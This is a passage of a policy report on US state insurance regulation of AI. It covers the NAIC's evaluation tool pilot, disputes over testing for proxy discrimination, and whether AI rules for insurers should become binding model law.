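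The August account describes how states used the questionnaires, but not what they learned about insurers' AI. The clearest published results are changes to the tool, which NAIC staff summarized in the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Regulators distinguished "AI systems" from the "AI models" inside them, explicitly requested the inventory that the earlier version had only implied, and added questions about explaining decisions and overseeing vendors' models.

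#### Does it ask for discrimination test results?

The tool does not expressly ask for approval rates, prices or claim payments by race, and the form has no place for them. Exhibit C requires an insurer to "discuss" how it tests a high-risk model's outputs, with unfair discrimination as one example alongside accuracy and model drift, and to give the date of the last test. It prescribes no testing method, so examiners get common questions but not the common measure CEJ wanted. One insurer could answer by describing monthly accuracy checks, and another by describing a comparison of claim denials by inferred race.

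Examiners can still ask for more, because states may add their own questions and the bulletin already lets regulators request testing records. Exhibit D's list of data also includes criminal convictions, education, income and neighborhood demographics, all of which could stand in for race. An examiner who sees one of these in a pricing model knows to check it, but would still need to find out whether it works as a proxy.

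CEJ's objection about risk ratings also applies to the tool, since the insurer sets the criteria for the "high-risk" models in Exhibit C. The September version makes those ratings easier to challenge because examiners can request the insurer's method and the rating of every model in the areas under review, including those the insurer considers low risk. Examiners want the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, so an insurer should not rate a claims model as low risk merely because an employee checks its output.

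One wording change gave both sides of the 2023 argument over "bias" what they wanted. An earlier version, in the NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025) materials, listed "bias" among the things an insurer might test for. Commenters asked for "unfair discrimination" or a clear definition, and the September version uses "unfair discrimination." An insurer can no longer answer that part of the question using a purely statistical meaning of bias, but it can still choose its own reading of the law.

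#### What consumers and insurers said

Consumer advocates were concerned about what the tool would do for people affected by a decision. At a November 2025 meeting, Peter Kochenburger noted that a model law was missing from the next meeting's agenda and feared that consumers' rights would be delayed, especially the right to review and correct information about themselves. Eric Ellsworth of Checkbook Health asked who is in charge when an AI system makes a determination and what recourse the consumer has. He also said it is hard to establish which record is authoritative when an insurer automates prior authorization, its advance approval of a treatment. Some commenters wanted whole processes tested as well as individual models, because a process can fail even when each model in it works.

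Some of the revisions went against consumers. Regulators removed questions about complaints from Exhibit A after receiving comments, although Amanda Theisen of Iowa said they still considered the information important and might collect it another way. Exhibit B still includes a question about complaints, but the wording has changed. The 2025 checklist covered how an insurer "ensures" that it tracks and addresses complaints about AI, while the 2026 checklist covers how it "considers" them. The line on consumer awareness changed from "ensures" to "promotes," with "as appropriate" added at the end. Because these are only questions, the new wording removes no legal duty, but it lowers the standard they imply.

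Insurers worried more about burden and exposure. In ACLI's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), a letter with proposed edits, the life insurers asked for a voluntary pilot with no penalties and no unfair use of the findings in later examinations. They also wanted to limit the tool to direct effects on consumers and drop Exhibit D, which they called overly burdensome and unclear. The regulators were also short of time at their December meeting, where they spent most of the session on the introduction and Exhibit A and never reached the other exhibits, according to an NAIC summary (2025).

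ACLI got some of this. The September version defines direct consumer impact and counts those models separately, but it still covers financial risk and keeps Exhibit D. The NAIC's pilot plan (2026) left states free to take other regulatory action on AI while the pilot ran. ACLI did better on confidentiality. The September version includes, almost word for word, a sentence ACLI proposed that tells regulators to cite the statutes protecting insurers' answers. Confidentiality may make insurers more candid, but it also prevents consumer advocates from checking whether an insurer's answers are adequate or whether the examiner pressed for better ones.

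#### The September 2026 revision

On September 17, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was expanding the pilot. The expansion added types of models, not states. The revised tool has separate columns for generalized linear models, which estimate an outcome by adding or multiplying the effects of several factors. Insurers have long used these models to set prices, and several commenters had wanted the tool to leave them out. Regulators included them and wrote that the models "are not without risk of causing unfair discrimination."

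This may be the most useful change for CEJ's purposes, because a simple pricing formula can contain a proxy for race just as a complex system can. But it came late. The pilot was due to end within weeks, although PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that some states might need longer. Regulators planned to take another round of comments in October and decide on a final version at their fall meeting.

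Two of the pilot states have also acted on their own. In November, California's insurance department asked insurers for information about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Connecticut's December proposal for ongoing testing would also require insurers to have a way to stop unauthorized actions by AI, Rodriguez reported.

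## Should the rules be binding law?

The model bulletin and the evaluation tool both rely on older statutes, and only the statutes bind insurers. A regulator can penalize an insurer if its claims model leads it to break state law on settling claims, or if it withholds records from a lawful examination. But the bulletin's own expectations, such as a written AIS Program, add no duties to those statutes, so a regulator cannot fine an insurer simply for failing to meet them. A model law could make those expectations binding in the states that enacted it.

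| The insurer... | Under the bulletin | Under a law that added the duty |
|---|---|---|
| has no written AIS Program | The regulator can ask how it controls its AI but cannot penalize the gap | The regulator can penalize the gap |
| never tests a pricing model for racial discrimination | The regulator can investigate the prices but cannot penalize the failure to test | The regulator can penalize the failure to test |
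| charges unfairly discriminatory rates | The regulator can act under the existing rating law | The same |
| refuses to show a customer the data behind a decision | The bulletin gives the customer no right to the data, though other laws may | The regulator can order the insurer to disclose it |

CEJ is most concerned about insurers' failure to test for discrimination. Regulators can already punish a discriminatory price, but someone has to find it first, and an insurer with no duty to test may never look for it.

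A model law could also define proxy discrimination. A bulletin cannot settle what the existing statutes mean, because courts decide that. But advocates would risk legislators choosing the insurers' definition, under which a factor that predicts claims is lawful however strongly it correlates with race.

CEJ asked for a model law in 2020, but the alternative it offered in 2023 was also a bulletin, though it made testing compulsory. Insurers could have objected that no statute required the tests, and a commissioner would have had to persuade a court that existing law implied them. A testing requirement would be easier to defend in a statute or a regulation, which is a binding rule that a department issues under powers the legislature has given it.

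### What the bulletin has changed

Hilton (2026) wrote in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* that the bulletin "carries no authority." Its expectations are not binding, but that description understates its influence, because insurers now know what examiners will ask for. Some of the expectations have also reached vendors through contracts. Jane Tran of Sixfold, which sells AI for underwriting, told regulators in August 2025 that her company had seen a contract that included compliance with the bulletin, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025). However, a vendor that breaks such a contract answers to the insurer, not to the regulator or the customer.

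States can add stricter terms. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) replaced a 2022 notice on big data and discriminatory practices, and calls for an annual certification from insurers based in the state. In *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*, the lawyers Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera wrote that the certification suggests Connecticut may intend to look deeply into insurers' data, including outside models. They noted that the NAIC had dropped big data from its own definitions.

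By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to a list from the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own regulations or guidance, which leaves 22 states with neither. Adoption has slowed. Twenty-one of the 25 jurisdictions acted in 2024, including Iowa, which had abstained in committee. Four more adopted it in 2025, and none did in the first four months of 2026. Florida and Louisiana are not on the list, but both could join the pilot of the evaluation tool because an examiner's power to ask about AI comes from examination law, not the bulletin.

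### Why the NAIC chose a bulletin

Birrane announced the choice of a bulletin over a model law in December 2022, before the NAIC had asked for public comment, and CEJ complained about the timing. The later comment periods were about the bulletin's wording, which gave the advocates little opportunity to argue for a model law.

In an interview with Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, Birrane said regulators would not have adopted a bulletin that dealt with proxy discrimination because "there is a fundamental disagreement among regulators as to that concept." She and her colleagues therefore wrote a text they could agree on, which she called "not the last word, just the next word." She said they also wanted to convince insurers and Washington that the states were already dealing with AI.

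Public statements by regulators support her account of the disagreement. In 2023, Ommen of Iowa doubted that regulators were ready to identify some of AI's unintentional effects, while Colorado was already preparing to test for them. The NAIC had adopted the clause on proxy discrimination in 2020, but agreement was easier then because the Principles were not binding and did not define the term.

Her explanation works less well for testing. Conway of Colorado had suggested that the bulletin either state that testing is expected or note that states may differ, and neither option required regulators to agree on what proxy discrimination means.

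Birnbaum acknowledged Birrane's candor but held her responsible for the lack of progress. Hilton quoted him as saying that the bulletin was "devoid of any actual guidance" and that its key message to insurers was "obey the law." This is close to the truth about discrimination. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), that state's version of the bulletin, opens with a reminder that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law. But Birnbaum was too harsh about governance, because the bulletin describes in some detail the controls and records that examiners expect. Birrane also could not have imposed the text alone, since the full membership adopted it.

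#### The revolving door

Some critics blame the NAIC's closeness to the industry. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that a "revolving door" between regulators and insurers weakens consumer protection. Its members picketed the NAIC's August 2025 meeting in Minneapolis and asked regulators to sign an anti-corruption pledge. Hilton reported that none of them signed it.

Birnbaum pointed to the career of Birrane, who left the law firm DLA Piper to become commissioner, served for four years, and returned to lead the firm's US insurance regulatory practice. Her biography there calls her "the primary author" of the bulletin. Birrane replied that she had not become commissioner to improve her practice ("I already had a great practice") and had stayed two years longer than planned because she believed in the work. A Republican governor appointed her, and his Democratic successor asked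 her to stay. She had also worked as counsel to the department that her father once led.

The NAIC replied that all regulators are subject to their own states' ethics laws and that the association has a conflict-of-interest policy. This does not address the main complaint, because the policy does not cover regulators who leave and immediately lobby their former colleagues. Still, the criticism is a better argument for improving ethics rules than an explanation of the bulletin. Birrane's return to a law firm does not show that she weakened the text, and because regulators were split, the result would probably have been similar under another chair.

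### The 2025 request for comment

In May 2025 an NAIC working group chaired by Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's commissioner, asked for views on a possible model law. The NAIC's *AI Request for Information* (2025) asked eight questions about the law and two about the evaluation tool. The group asked whether existing laws would protect consumers from unfair discrimination and unethical practices as AI develops. It also asked for reactions to governance, transparency and accountability as three "pillars" for the law. Most of the other questions were about scope, such as whether one law should cover every kind of insurance, whether small insurers should have lighter duties, and whether vendors needed a separate law. None of the questions mentioned proxy discrimination or testing.

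The group received 33 written responses and heard from speakers on August 12. The minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) record the speakers' arguments.

All seven industry groups that spoke opposed starting on a model law. Matt Vece of APCIA argued that existing law provides redress, since customers can complain or sue and regulators can impose penalties up to the loss of an insurer's license. Lindsey Klarkowski of the mutual insurers' association compared AI to a calculator or a spreadsheet, a tool for activities that the law already covers. Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council said the Justice Department had needed no new law to reach a recent settlement with a property management company over price-fixing with AI tools.

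Harrison's example works because everyone agrees that price-fixing is illegal, however a company does it. Regulators and insurers do not agree on whether proxy discrimination is illegal, so existing law gives no clear answer. Vece also assumes that customers know enough to complain. A driver who pays more because of a data broker's mistake may never learn that the broker was involved.

Peter Kochenburger, a consumer representative, proposed a fourth pillar to deal with that problem. Consumers would have a right to know which data about them an insurer uses and how, and to correct errors. This would include data from social media and shopping habits. Federal credit-reporting law already gives people some of these rights over consumer reports, but insurers' data now extend well beyond those reports. The next day, the NAIC committee heard that the NAIC was also rewriting its model privacy regulation,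 with sections on privacy notices and on limits on selling and disclosing personal information.

Colorado was the only state to speak in favor of a model law. Jason Lapham of its insurance division wanted to keep discussing one that would cover governance and quantitative testing of outcomes, which is close to CEJ's position. New Hampshire's department believed it already had enough authority. It wanted states to see how insurers respond to examinations under the bulletin and to consider legislation if they found gaps. Virginia's department called a model law premature and preferred to have more states adopt the bulletin.

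#### Health care changes the argument

Most of the other support came from patients' and doctors' groups, which worried mainly about denials of care, not the price of insurance. Lucy Culp of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society cited an NAIC survey in which about 68% of health insurers used or planned to use AI to review prior authorization requests. She wanted a common minimum standard across states and consistent testing, because insurers that govern themselves look for bias in different ways. The American Hospital Association asked for plain explanations of AI's role in a denial and for a qualified clinician to review every recommendation to deny. A cancer doctors' association cited reports of algorithms denying hundreds of thousands of claims at an average of 1.2 seconds per review.

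The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association replied that its members had already decided not to deny care without review by a qualified clinician. Maine's superintendent, Robert Carey, asked whether a person also reviews non-clinical denials, such as when the insurer decides that the policy does not cover a service. The association's representative wanted to check before answering. Carey's question exposes a weakness in relying on a voluntary commitment, since insurers decide which denials it applies to and can withdraw it.

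These groups gave the model law more supporters but also changed what it might contain. A state could require human review of every denied treatment without requiring any insurer to check its car insurance prices for racial proxies.

### Wait for evidence, or act?

Humphreys told the NAIC committee on August 13 that he had not said his group would write a model law. The group took up the question on September 29. According to NAIC (2025) minutes, Humphreys laid out the choice between pursuing a law and waiting for the pilot's results. He mentioned narrower possibilities, such as a law on disclosure or one for health insurance only.

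Hilton (2025) reports in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* that Conway called it "vitally important" to move forward. Conway warned that if insurance regulators did nothing, other state bodies and the federal government would step in. Ommen thought moving forward might be premature, but said he did not mean that legal action was unnecessary. He wanted regulators to use the bulletin and the evaluation tool to learn what insurers were doing, and then decide. Kochenburger answered that anyone could call AI rules premature indefinitely, because the technology changes so quickly.

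Ommen's approach is sensible for governance, where examinations can show whether insurers keep inventories, check their vendors and correct errors. It is much less useful for discrimination, because the evaluation tool includes no express request for results by race. The pilot is therefore unlikely to show whether existing law leaves racial discrimination undetected, and regulators who want that evidence will have to request it.

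In November 2025, Kochenburger raised the lack of a model law. Humphreys replied that regulators had made no decision and that he wanted to poll them on disclosure and transparency, according to NAIC minutes. He also described the pilot as a way to find gaps that might justify a law. David Snyder of APCIA said the industry was united against a model law but wanted to work with the NAIC on further guidance.

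The NAIC spent much of 2026 putting the bulletin into practice. Its staff presented on the subject in March, according to NAIC (2026). In April, Hilton reported that regulators were also developing four levels of risk for AI systems, from low to unacceptable, and considering "model cards," short standard summaries of how a system works and what data it uses. Regulators planned to settle the evaluation tool at the fall meeting in Dallas on November 14–17, according to *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026). As of early December 2026, the NAIC does not appear to have decided to draft a model law on AI.

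Vendors may face new rules sooner. A separate NAIC group has proposed that certain suppliers of data and models register with regulators if insurers use their products in ways that directly affect consumers. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that the group might narrow the plan after comments from industry. Registration would give regulators more direct access to information they now have to seek through insurers. The consumer representatives had wanted regulators to have such access in 2023.

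### The legislators' rival model

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state legislators, also drafts model laws. In 2025 it introduced one on insurers' use of AI, adapted from a bill that had failed in Florida. Under the draft, only a qualified human professional may decide to deny all or part of a claim. That person must first check the accuracy of any AI output, and the insurer must keep detailed records of what the person did, Hilton reported.

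On claim denials, the draft is stricter than the NAIC's bulletin, but it would not meet CEJ's main demand. A reviewer who checks claims one at a time could find every denial defensible and still not notice that the model sends Black customers' claims for investigation more often, because that pattern is visible only across many claims. The draft's rule on denials also does not address pricing. Human review can become a formality if the reviewer has only a few seconds for each claim, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how closely regulators examined the records.

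Several insurance trade associations opposed the draft in a joint letter. They objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" that ignored differences between AI models and between kinds of insurance, and called any model law on AI premature. The first objection has some merit, because a rule written with medical denials in mind may add little when software rejects a duplicate bill for a broken windshield. But legislators could address this by limiting the rule to certain kinds of claims rather than waiting.

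NCOIL planned to return to the draft in November 2025. AI was on the agenda again when the council met in Boston in July 2026, according to NCOIL (2026). If NCOIL adopts the draft, each state legislature would still have to enact it.

### Connecticut, health claims and federal law

Connecticut's December 2026 proposal, which Rodriguez reported, would have insurers test AI in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis, whereas the model bulletin only encourages testing. If Connecticut adopts a regulation, the department can penalize insurers that don't test, but another bulletin would only make the existing expectations firmer. What insurers must test for is as important as the legal form, because the proposal would meet CEJ's demand only if it required them to compare results by protected class.

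Connecticut's commissioner, Josh Hershman, discussed the bulletin's wording on *Break Some Dishes*, a podcast from the insurance technology company Zinnia. The summary of the interview describes "testing" as an ambiguous word that leaves insurers "frozen." A more precise requirement could therefore help insurers as well as consumers.

Other parts of state government are acting too, much as Conway predicted. In September, Connecticut introduced rules on AI for its state employee and partnership health plans, which cover more than 270,000 people, according to *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (Udoma, 2026). An emergency doctors' group told the August 2025 hearing that Senate Bill 815 in Texas lets the insurance commissioner inspect at any time the AI that reviewers use to judge whether care is necessary. These measures have more legal force than the bulletin, but they cover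 health care and don't address most of CEJ's concerns about pricing.

President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after the warning, states were increasingly doing so while Congress had stalled. State insurance laws also have unusual protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which prevents a federal statute from overriding a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still write a law that expressly covers insurers' AI. Until it does, the main obstacle to binding rules is disagreement among the states.
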